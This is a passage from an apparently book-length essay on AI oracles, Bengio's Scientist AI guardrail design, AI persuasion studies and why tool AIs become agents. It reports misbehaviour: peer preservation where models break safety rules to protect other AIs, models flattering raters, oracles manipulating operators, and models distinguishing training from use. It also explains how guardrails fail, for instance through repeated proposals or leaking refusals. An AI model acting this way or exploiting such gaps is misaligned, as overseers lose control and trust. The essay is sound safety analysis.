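The other design from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but leaves little room for manipulation. The oracle can only pick its answer from a list that its designers have checked, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange. The designers reward it after seeing what happens. For example, if people ask which of five shares will do best next week, it might get a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the third and 0 for the last.

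Since people see the answers, they can ask questions that an automatic system could not score. Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest asking the oracle which of several research projects will be most successful. The funder pays for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, which can be an entirely subjective judgment.

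Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers limits how much information it can give. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If they cannot check the first half before asking for the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. For the same reason, an oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer. If it also optimized for later rewards, it could spread a harmful message over many harmless-looking replies.

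A short list does not prevent self-fulfilling answers. Suppose shares in company A would rise by 5% and shares in company B by 4%, and that a recommendation from the oracle adds 2 points to either. Naming A is correct, because A then rises by 7%. Naming B is also correct, because B then rises by 6% and beats A's 5%. The oracle's answer therefore partly decides which share does better. To avoid this, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives one. Users may find this hard to check, especially in markets, where a trusted forecaster can easily move prices. Even a one-word answer can have large effects. A "yes" to the question of whether a bank will fail could do as much damage as a long report.

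### Predicting what a harmful AI would write

Even a predictor with no incentive to influence anyone can produce a manipulative answer if it correctly predicts that a manipulator would have written it. A language model trained only to predict text continues a document in the way that seems most likely, which requires estimating who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to guessing who played an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the player would have been a brilliant human, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer.

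Suppose researchers ask such a model for a document that solves a very hard problem, hoping for what a brilliant human would write. The more impressive the document, the less likely it is that a human wrote it. In an invented example, the model assigns a 1% probability that a hostile superintelligent AI already exists and would produce whatever document the researchers describe. If humans alone had a 50% chance of producing the document, the probability that the AI wrote it would be about 2%. If humans had only a 0.1% chance, that probability would rise to 91%. A faithful prediction would then probably be the model's best guess at what a hostile AI would write to deceive its readers.

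A model that imitates a hostile superintelligence can be dangerous even if it is not superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human researcher who is doing their best to imitate one. They also give an early hint of the problem: after a GPT-3.5 model had written a short article called "The future of AI", they prompted it to name the author, and it answered "an AI writer". They acknowledge that its later training may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

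They consider several remedies:

- **Describe a world with less AI.** Users could ask for research from a world in which a disaster had destroyed the chip factories. This makes it less likely that someone builds a hostile AI later, but not that one already exists.
- **Predict the past.** A model trained only on older data is less likely to suspect an AI author, but it also knows less.
- **Remove AI-written text from the training data.** The filter would have to be very reliable, and an AI could still influence what people write.
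- **Ask for less.** Users could request only work that people could plausibly have produced, and split large problems into separate, more modest requests.

Asking for less seems the most dependable of these, but it gives up the superhuman answers that would make an oracle most valuable. The problem's urgency depends on whether models really work this way. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that models were mostly not predicting the real future, and they were unsure whether a model trained on human ratings can still be described as a pure predictor. Their argument applies most clearly to a powerful model trained only to predict.

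### How much can text alone move people?

Depositors who trust a forecaster don't need persuading to act on its forecast. An oracle that could also change people's minds would have much wider influence, and experiments now provide good evidence of how well AI does this.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table compares each group of human persuaders with the AI, in points on the scale, after subtracting the change among people who chatted about something non-political.

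| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

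The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This gives some support for limiting an oracle's output, although even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a well-prepared champion. Persuasion tended to increase with the number of claims, whether or not they were accurate, and participants were very poor at noticing when a partner made false ones.

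When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. They could no longer detect any effect on donations.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had a normal chatbot, and one also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

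Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert effect would amount to about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of the open conversation to about 21.

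Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to attempt it. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the chatbot mention it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Brief mentions also had little effect on those who saw them. Users still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues caution that their instructions were deliberately restrained and that a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Outside experiments, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence so far of an effect that matches AI's persuasive skill.

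None of these studies tests the case that Armstrong and O'Rourke feared, in which a superintelligent oracle talks its operators into releasing it. They are more informative about ordinary advice, but unlike most of Velez and colleagues' participants, an oracle's user has chosen the topic and wants to read the answer. She also knows that an AI wrote it, which may make her less critical. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people argue back less, and are persuaded more, when they believe they are talking to an AI, because they see little point in trying to change its mind.

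A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to her situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either gave a balanced view or followed hidden instructions to present social media more positively. The hidden instructions moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of eight weeks of occasional remarks and nearly half the effect of open persuasion, though the comparison is rough because the topic and questions were different.

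## Can a predictor be trained so that it has no goals of its own?

Scientist AI is a plan for a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no preference about what happens when people read its estimates. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal that year, is trying to build it. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers because it earns a reward only when nobody reads the answer. Bengio wants a predictor that never acquires a reason to manipulate its readers, so that people can read its answers normally.

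*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* outlined a system that forms theories to explain observed data and uses them to answer questions. Its only action is to compute a probability. Bengio and fifteen co-authors published the formal argument in July 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They list requirements that a future system would have to meet, prove some of the consequences of meeting them, and argue informally for the rest, but they do not report a working system.

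### Two sources of unwanted goals

*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) traces the bad behaviour of current models to the two stages of their training. In the first stage, models learn to imitate human writing. People write while pursuing goals, and they often write about staying alive and controlling their circumstances, so a model that imitates them well also picks up the patterns that go with those goals. In the second stage, developers reward models partly for answers that people approve of, and a model can win approval by flattering its raters or hiding things from them. A system that has learned to seek rewards also has the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to stay switched on.

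It is hard to tell from the behaviour alone which training stage caused it. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses peer preservation, in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. This doesn't seem to serve the user's goal, which suggests that the model is imitating its training text. But Bengio notes that agents with overlapping goals also have reason to cooperate, and he presents all these explanations as hypotheses. Scientist AI would address both causes by rewriting the training text, which should stop the imitation, and by following the rule of consequence invariance, which forbids rewards for approval.

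### Keeping "someone claimed X" apart from "X"

Before training, software would turn every source into records of two kinds. Factual records cover direct measurements, the output of computer code and proven mathematical results. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that someone said something, with the source, place and date. For example, if the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, the software would record only that the society made this claim in 2025. The predictor has to estimate from all its evidence whether the claim is true.

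Suppose that dozens of websites claim that a supplement prevents colds. A model that imitates text will tend to repeat the claim, while Scientist AI has to weigh explanations for why the websites make it. For illustration, say it initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true. It estimates a 90% chance that the websites would promote the supplement if it worked, and a 60% chance if it didn't, because the manufacturer pays them. Their claims therefore multiply the odds that the supplement works by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability only to about 14%. If a trial then finds no benefit, and that result is nine times as likely for a useless supplement as for one that works, the probability falls below 2%.

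Statisticians call the result of such a calculation a Bayesian posterior, and the starting assumptions a prior. The prior for Scientist AI would cover every theory that people can express in words, mathematics or code, with more weight on shorter ones. Nobody can calculate that posterior exactly, so developers would train a neural network to approximate it, using a loss (a measure of error) that reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior.

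This works only if the network learns to treat "X is true" as a statement about X rather than about what well-informed people would say. Most of its data would consist of claims, so it would rarely see the truth stated directly. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the system to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever a source claims X. They expect the system to learn the intended meaning because one fact about a drug can explain laboratory readings, journal articles and patients' reports in several languages, while a purely social explanation has to account for each separately. This argument is fairly convincing for drugs, but less so where measurements are scarce and sources copy one another, because a widespread belief then explains the text about as well as the truth would. Bengio and colleagues treat their expectation as an assumption to test, for example by checking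 whether the system answers paraphrases and contradictions consistently.

They also have no finished method for rewriting the sources. They specify what the rewritten data must look like, but someone still has to build software that can sort a large part of the internet. It would have to classify a figure in a laboratory's report, for instance, as a measurement or only the laboratory's claim about one. If this is unclear, it should record a claim, which is cautious but leaves the predictor with fewer established facts.

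### One query, from question to answer

The trained predictor takes a statement and returns a probability, such as 5% for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a riskier example, in which a user enters the claim that a recipe with three steps, X, Y and Z, will yield five grams or more of a deadly poison. With a few invented figures to fill the gaps, the system would handle it like this:

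1. A component called the Explainer suggests statements that bear on the question, such as "step Y yields a stable compound".
2. The predictor gives that statement a 60% chance of being true. It estimates that the recipe has a 90% chance of working if the compound is stable and a 2.5% chance if not. The average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 55%, which is LawZero's figure.
3. Before the user sees anything, the surrounding software, called the scaffold, asks the predictor how likely a harmful event would be if it released the 55%. LawZero's figure is 30%. The scaffold also asks how likely the event would be if it released nothing. Say that this is 1%.
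4. The difference is too large, so the scaffold returns the word "noprediction".

The Explainer's main purpose is to save computation, since no system could average over every statement that might matter. It also gives people a list of reasons to inspect. The predictor evaluates each statement the Explainer suggests, so a plausible but false one should have little effect on the prediction.

The guardrail in the last two steps measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

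ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 3.75

Releasing the answer would therefore multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The scaffold withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by a chosen threshold or more, regardless of the total risk. If the user already had good instructions and the risk without an answer were 29%, the answer would raise the log-odds by only about 0.05, so a scaffold with a threshold of 0.1 would release it.

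This rule still lets some information leak. Suppose the system releases low estimates for recipes that won't work and withholds high estimates for those that will. Someone who submits fifty recipes can then tell from the refusals which ones are promising. The check on each answer doesn't prevent this because it compares releasing that answer with refusing, and the refusal itself reveals the information.

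Small risks can also add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds by 0.01 and these increases added together, they would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and turn a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the system's total effect, compared with a system that never answers. This total would also include the effect of what people learn from refusals. They leave developers to show that the checks on single answers keep the total below the limit.

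### Training without a stake in the outcome

A forecaster who can influence events can be accurate by making their own predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then loses on purpose. Consequence invariance, the rule against selecting a model for its effects on the world, should keep a predictor from learning to do this.

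Under this rule, developers must train the predictor on a fixed collection of records. They may not score it on what happens after people read its answers, or use those results to choose between saved versions of it. They may still train it to answer questions about consequences, even the consequences of its own answers, because they score such answers against what the existing evidence supports.

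Ordinary pretraining on old text nearly follows this rule, but it doesn't separate claims from facts, so Scientist AI depends on both the rule and that separation.

Events that follow the predictor's answers may enter the data for a later predictor. This resembles the repeated retraining in the bank example, which removed the incentive to cause a panic but could still settle on one. A company that keeps the designs its customers like and drops the others is also selecting, more slowly, for effects on people, even if every training run follows the rules.

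Under the formal definition, a consequence-invariant process must treat possible futures and swapped versions of them alike. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two companies wins a contract, and nothing in the past favours either. If training gives a predictor a better score because publishing its answers helps company A, then exchanging the two companies in every possible future would change the score, so that training is not consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior satisfies the condition.

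The test only covers preferences between futures that the prior treats as equally likely. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecasts influence its direction. An invariant predictor can't steer the marker to a spot on the right from wherever it is, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards the mirror-image spot on the left. But it can steer the marker to the middle, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such swaps between mirror-image futures exist, which Bengio and colleagues call a critical caveat but don't analyse. An AI's escape from human control has no obvious mirror image, so the formal condition may offer little protection in the case that matters most.

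### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Even if nothing in training rewards a predictor for steering the world, training could still produce one that does so by accident. The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues puts a limit on this. The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the odds of that event by more than the total limit. Then, at every point in training:

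probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The definitions of the two factors group all possible predictors into bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

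The proof is short. If at most 1 in 1,000 predictors in each band is dangerous at the start, and training makes them at most 10 times as common within a band, then at most 1% are dangerous in every band afterwards. The overall share is therefore also at most 1%, however training moves predictors between bands. The hard part is showing that the initial share of dangerous predictors and the factor by which training increases it are both small.

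Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, Scientist AI checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, with 100 risky replies to each, the predictor would have to wrongly classify all 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

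That number comes almost entirely from treating the errors as independent, which Bengio and colleagues do only for illustration. Errors in a neural network often share a cause. For example, a predictor that wrongly learned that warm, encouraging messages are always harmless might make all 10,000 errors at once. The next table applies the bound to invented values.

| Situation | R_shell | C_bad | Bound |
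|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs 10,000 independent errors | 10^−20,000 | 1,000,000 | 10^−19,994 |
| One flaw, found in 1 of 10,000 predictors, causes every error | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.1% |
| The same flaw, but training strongly favours it | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 50% |
| A single error is enough to cause the harm | 0.01 | 10 | 10% |

When the errors are independent, it hardly matters what training does, but when they share a cause, the system's safety depends on C_bad, and therefore on the assumption that training does not happen to favour the flaw.

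The argument that a predictor can be trained without goals of its own is that no part of the training signal encourages dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if whatever makes a predictor easy to find also tends to make it dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could fail if the dangerous errors barely affected the loss. Partly for this reason, they require a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, so that getting them wrong increases the predictor's loss.

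No one can calculate either factor directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment that could prove them wrong, in which researchers would train many predictors, search for dangerous ones with similar losses, and check whether these are common. Finding none would not prove that R_shell is small. Random networks are also hardly ever accurate, so sampling them would reveal little about the low-loss bands where a useful predictor would end up.

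A simpler result avoids C_bad. If training brought the predictor arbitrarily close to the posterior, the system would be as safe as a guardrail that used the posterior itself. But developers would need unlimited computing power to bring it that close, and would still have to show that this ideal guardrail was good enough.

### Hidden optimisers, self-fulfilling forecasts and unspoken knowledge

Training might produce an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues goals nobody specified. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound holds whatever the source of the danger. To cause serious harm, an inner optimiser would have to make the predictor underestimate risks repeatedly. Either its scheming would appear in the explanations or the false estimates would raise the loss.

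This works well against a process that pursues its goal all the time. It is weaker against one that answers accurately in training and gives false answers only once deployed, because an inner optimiser is a shared cause that makes errors occur together. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which would make a long plan harder to carry out, but a process that could identify opportunities from the questions themselves might not need memory.

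An experiment suggests that ordinary language models may be able to tell training from use. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence of a text, then asked it which sentence that was. They either switched off some of the activity, as developers sometimes do during training, or added random noise, as developers sometimes do when a model is in use. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from a few examples to tell the two disturbances apart. This makes it riskier to assume that a predictor will behave in use as it did in training, though the experiment doesn't show that models use this ability to deceive anyone.

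Self-fulfilling forecasts raise a different difficulty, because more than one forecast can be correct once published. The scaffold uses the predictor to estimate what would happen if it published a given number, and looks for a number that would stay correct. In the bank run from the previous section, 10%, 60% and 90% would all stay correct. Unlike a system that maximises its score, the scaffold would choose among them by a written rule that people can check, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. Under that rule, it would publish 10%, and the bank would probably survive. The system would still influence the outcome, but by a rule that its developers chose openly.

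Sometimes any forecast becomes wrong once it is published, as in the Covid example, where officials impose distancing only if the forecast is above 50%. Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the number closest to the true probability that would result from publishing it. If the chance of many cases were 10% with distancing and 90% without, that number would be 50%, which is 40 percentage points too low because officials would not impose distancing. A separate forecast for each policy would be much more useful to officials.

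A third objection is that a model may know something that its answers don't reveal. Alignment researchers call getting at this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI should make it easier, because users can ask whether a claim is true and not only what people say about it. The Explainer also has to put its reasons into sentences whose probabilities feed into the final answer, so an explanation that didn't support its conclusion would raise the loss. But this covers only knowledge that the system can put into words. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could contain beliefs that never reach the Explainer, and they rely on the bound to limit the damage.

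### What the safety argument does not cover

The theorem covers harm from the predictor's own hidden goals, but not harm from people who misuse an honest predictor. This is a serious omission for a system that can judge whether a recipe for a toxin will work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible for hidden goals, since sustained lying makes a predictor less accurate. But greater accuracy makes misuse more dangerous, because accurate answers also help a poisoner. The guardrail should refuse many such requests, but the proof doesn't show that it will stop people who try to bypass it.

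The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, because danger is measured by what the posterior implies, and the posterior can be wrong. If no existing data hinted that a new chemical was toxic, a predictor that called it safe would be working correctly, and people would still get hurt. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the training data to steer the predictor, and they leave open what happens when several predictors interact.

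The designers must also describe the harm they want to prevent. Bengio and colleagues admit that a description that withstood heavy optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their own description can be imperfect because nothing trains the predictor to exploit its gaps. This is an advantage, but it is smaller when a separate agent is looking for actions that the guardrail will allow.

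### From guardrail to agent

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first to check actions proposed by other companies' agents. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that chance was too high. For example, before an agent could install a software update, the predictor would estimate the chance that the update opens a security hole or shuts down a service. *AI Safety* describes such a predictor as one useful part of a larger safety system, which would still need independent checks and controls on what the agent can do.

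Refusing is also harder for an agent than for a question-answering system. Withholding a probability usually changes nothing, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could be worse than letting it finish. Bengio and colleagues say that agents need a safe default for such cases, and that their analysis assumes doing nothing is the cautious choice.

An agent can also keep proposing harmful actions until the guardrail approves one. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 harmful actions and an agent proposes 5,000 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%, assuming that the mistakes are independent. This can happen even if the predictor is honest and doesn't collude with the agent. Operators could reduce the risk by stopping an agent after a few refusals.

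In the longer term, Bengio proposes building the agent from the predictor. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Bengio would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal while remaining safe, and then choose actions accordingly. The same model would serve as agent and guardrail, so he thinks neither would have a reason to outwit the other. Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics could give such an agent the same kind of safety guarantees, but the July paper leaves agents to future work. Searching for the action with the highest estimated probability would also tend to select actions that the predictor overrates, as in other cases of Goodhart's law. This would happen even with an honest predictor, because honest estimates contain errors too.

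### Will it work, and will it come in time?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises several doubts about the 2025 proposal. One is that if someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an agent to do it. Tallinn raised the same worry about tool AI earlier, and the guardrail addresses it only if the predictor recognises the danger in the plan.

The same critic argues that no system can learn what causes what just by watching, because correlations alone don't distinguish a cause from an effect or from a shared cause. This objection seems too strong, since the training data would include medical trials and other experiments in which people have already intervened. A reader also replied that causes generally come before their effects. The critic answered that a system limited to such knowledge would be an index of human science, not a scientist. That is a fair point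 about new discoveries, which require new experiments. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold or people run these and give the results to the predictor.

Wiblin also mentioned criticisms that the method may be less reliable in practice than in theory, and that it may arrive too late because the leading companies are moving so fast. He doubted Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than its competitors, since companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio answered that the companies were focused on competing with one another and had not yet seen the mathematics. He offered no assurance that the method would be ready in time, but argued that even a 1% chance of everyone dying justifies trying several approaches at once. That is a good reason to fund the research, though it doesn't make the research likely to succeed.

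Cost adds to the delay. The design can reuse existing kinds of neural network and much of the text used to train current models, but the safety argument requires developers to train the predictor from scratch rather than adapt an existing language model. According to Wiblin, a system on the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, and by April 2026 LawZero had raised about 35 million. In July, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and test core components. In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars. That money should pay for serious experiments, but probably not for a system as large as the leading models.

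LawZero has planned two sets of experiments. In one, researchers train small models from scratch with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, they adapt existing models to behave more like Scientist AI. The second approach gives up the mathematical guarantees but could quickly show whether honesty improves without a large loss of ability. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from either set, though the list was incomplete and omitted the July paper. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that month that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

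## Why do developers turn tools into agents, and can they do without them?

A tool AI needs a person to carry out its suggestions, and that person's time can quickly become the most expensive part of the work. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents are worth more than tools because they don't have to wait for anyone's approval. He argues that they also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to compute, which data to gather and which experiment to run will learn more than one that is limited to what people give it. If he is right, people who insist on tools will fall behind competitors who don't.

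### The cost of waiting for approval

Branwen starts with Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only some of its steps get faster. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed. The better the AI gets, the more this matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programmer spends ten minutes reviewing every change a coding tool proposes:

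| Time the tool needs | Review's share of the total | Speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 14% | 1.2 times |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 91% | 11 times |

The review takes as long in the last row as in the first, but a company that insists on it gives up far more.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by mostly choosing among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of their human members, sometimes through a slip of the mouse. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

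The chess and trading examples still hold, but both activities have a clear score and reward speed. Branwen's other main example, military drones, is harder to judge. He argues that operational pressure is leading the pilots who oversee American drones to approve decisions without real review, and he expects the drones to become fully autonomous. Law and public opinion may matter as much as speed for drones. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can delay agents, though he thinks the pressure to use them will always remain.

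Amdahl's law also implies that human approval adds little delay when another step takes much longer. A drug trial takes years, so a specialist who spends a week studying a tool's proposal before the trial hardly delays the result. An agent has little advantage over a tool when neither can speed up the slowest step.

### Learning by acting

Branwen gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as intelligent as tools. An agent can always decide to do nothing except report, so it can do whatever a tool can. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how much better an agent would be.

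Letting a system choose its own data can greatly reduce how much it needs. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest toxic dose among 1,000 possible doses, and each test shows whether a single dose is toxic. A system that chooses its own tests can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs about ten tests. A system that receives results for 200 randomly chosen doses will typically still have about ten candidates left. Branwen cites similar theoretical results. In some simple problems, reaching an error rate of ε takes about 1/ε examples if they arrive at random, but only about log(1/ε) if the learner picks them.

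Some skills are almost impossible to learn without practice. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system couldn't learn to grip just by studying it. AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals at the board game Go, began by predicting the moves of human players. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that never came up in human games.

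However, Branwen uses "action" for very different things:

| What the system chooses | Example | Effect outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of its input to concentrate on | The attention mechanism in language models | None |
| How long to compute | Extra steps for a hard question | Uses more computing time |
| Which examples to learn from | Asking people to label the pictures it is least sure about | Uses people's time |
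| How to build the next network | Automated search through designs | Produces a new system |
| Which experiment to run | Adaptive medical trials, robot practice | Direct |

A tool can make most of these choices and remain a tool. Chatbots use attention, and many reason for longer about harder questions, but they still only answer. AlphaGo made all its practice moves on a simulated board. A tool can even recommend the next experiment and leave people to run it, as Karnofsky suggested for data collection. The chemist could easily run ten tests that way, but if a robot needs 100,000 attempts to learn a grip, nobody could approve them one at a time. Much of the intelligence argument therefore also depends on speed, and it is strongest for skills that require a lot of real-world practice.

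Branwen himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Language models have since shown how much a system can learn by predicting human-written text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make these models better at carrying out tasks, which fits his view that it is the least bad way to learn control.

### How little it takes to convert a tool

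Tallinn's "master program", which would turn a planning tool into an agent by carrying out whatever it recommended, was a thought experiment in 2011. Programmers now build such programs routinely. With a language model, the loop looks like this:

1. Give the model a goal, a list of commands it may use and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Ask it for the next command.
3. Run the command.
4. Add the result to the record and go back to step 2, unless the model reports that it has finished.

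A few dozen lines of code are enough to turn a language model into an agent. The model itself doesn't have to change; it still takes in text and returns text. Gwern Branwen thought the danger of a tool behaving like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model trained only to predict text, could imitate one.

The loop is only useful if the model's suggestions are good enough. Suppose a job takes 40 commands and a single wrong one ruins it. A model that gets each command right 95% of the time finishes about 13% of such jobs, while one that gets each right 99.5% of the time finishes about 82%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and correct mistakes, but they show how a modest improvement in a tool can turn an unreliable agent into a useful one. Developers who improve a tool therefore also improve the agents that other people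 build from it, even if they only want to sell a better tool.

Developers can also turn a tool into an agent without giving it any new actions. YouTube's recommendation system used to predict which video a viewer would watch next. Its engineers then trained it with a reinforcement learning method that accounted for each recommendation's later effects. Branwen quotes the lead researcher, who called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years and said the system could now lead users "toward a different state". The system still displayed a list of videos and left every click to the viewer, so it was still a tool by Karnofsky's definition. But it was now trained to choose lists for their effects on people, which violates consequence invariance.

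Branwen thinks something similar has probably happened to Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool. If Google keeps testing small changes on users and adopting the ones that increase traffic or advertising revenue, the whole process, which he calls a "secret agent", is optimising for those results, whatever the route-finding code does.

### Could bounded services do the same work?

Drexler expects AI systems to take over nearly every task, and he expects some of these systems to be agents. But he disputes that anyone needs to combine all their abilities in one agent with open-ended goals. He proposes instead a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, including one that develops new services. He argues that together they could do whatever a general agent could, so building the agent would add danger and very little value.

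Translation is his clearest example of how broad knowledge and great skill don't have to lead to long-term plans. A translator benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, and a superhuman translator might know more of all three than any person. But its task ends once it returns the translated text. If its developers train it for quality and low running costs, training will tend to remove any computation that doesn't help it translate.

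Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. AI research consists of tasks that people do, so if AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over these too. Progress would then speed up without any single program rewriting itself. People could test each new system before releasing it and have independent systems check one another's work.

This also gives Drexler an answer to Branwen on speed. People can guide and monitor automated research from outside, without approving every step. In a military crisis, AI might have to react faster than any person, but people could still choose the overall strategy at their own pace from a set of excellent options. Drexler finds the arguments for handing over strategic decisions "surprisingly weak". His view seems right for large, occasional decisions but is less convincing for a company that makes thousands of small decisions a day,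 because those can add up to a strategy that nobody chose.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Branwen quotes, that nobody could write special-purpose software for every job in a modern economy. It would take too long, and the jobs would change before the programmers had finished. Software that could learn new tasks for itself would have a great advantage, but it would require general intelligence. Drexler's service for developing services is meant to meet this need, but it would have to understand almost any task well enough to automate it. A single service would then have a large part of general intelligence after all, and the safety of the arrangement would depend on whether that service stops once it has delivered its product.

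Drexler also concedes that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. Powerful services would make a general agent easier to build, and he thinks somebody probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. Interacting services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He makes a fairly strong case that people could do without open-ended agents, but not that they will.

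Developers have so far not followed Drexler's plan very closely. He expected advanced AI to consist of many specialised components, but the leading companies have built general models and sell them for almost every use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that helped engineers move software to new systems, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. But most of this was the kind of bounded work Drexler had in mind, in which someone sets a task and the model works until it is done.

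### Was the 2012 prediction right?

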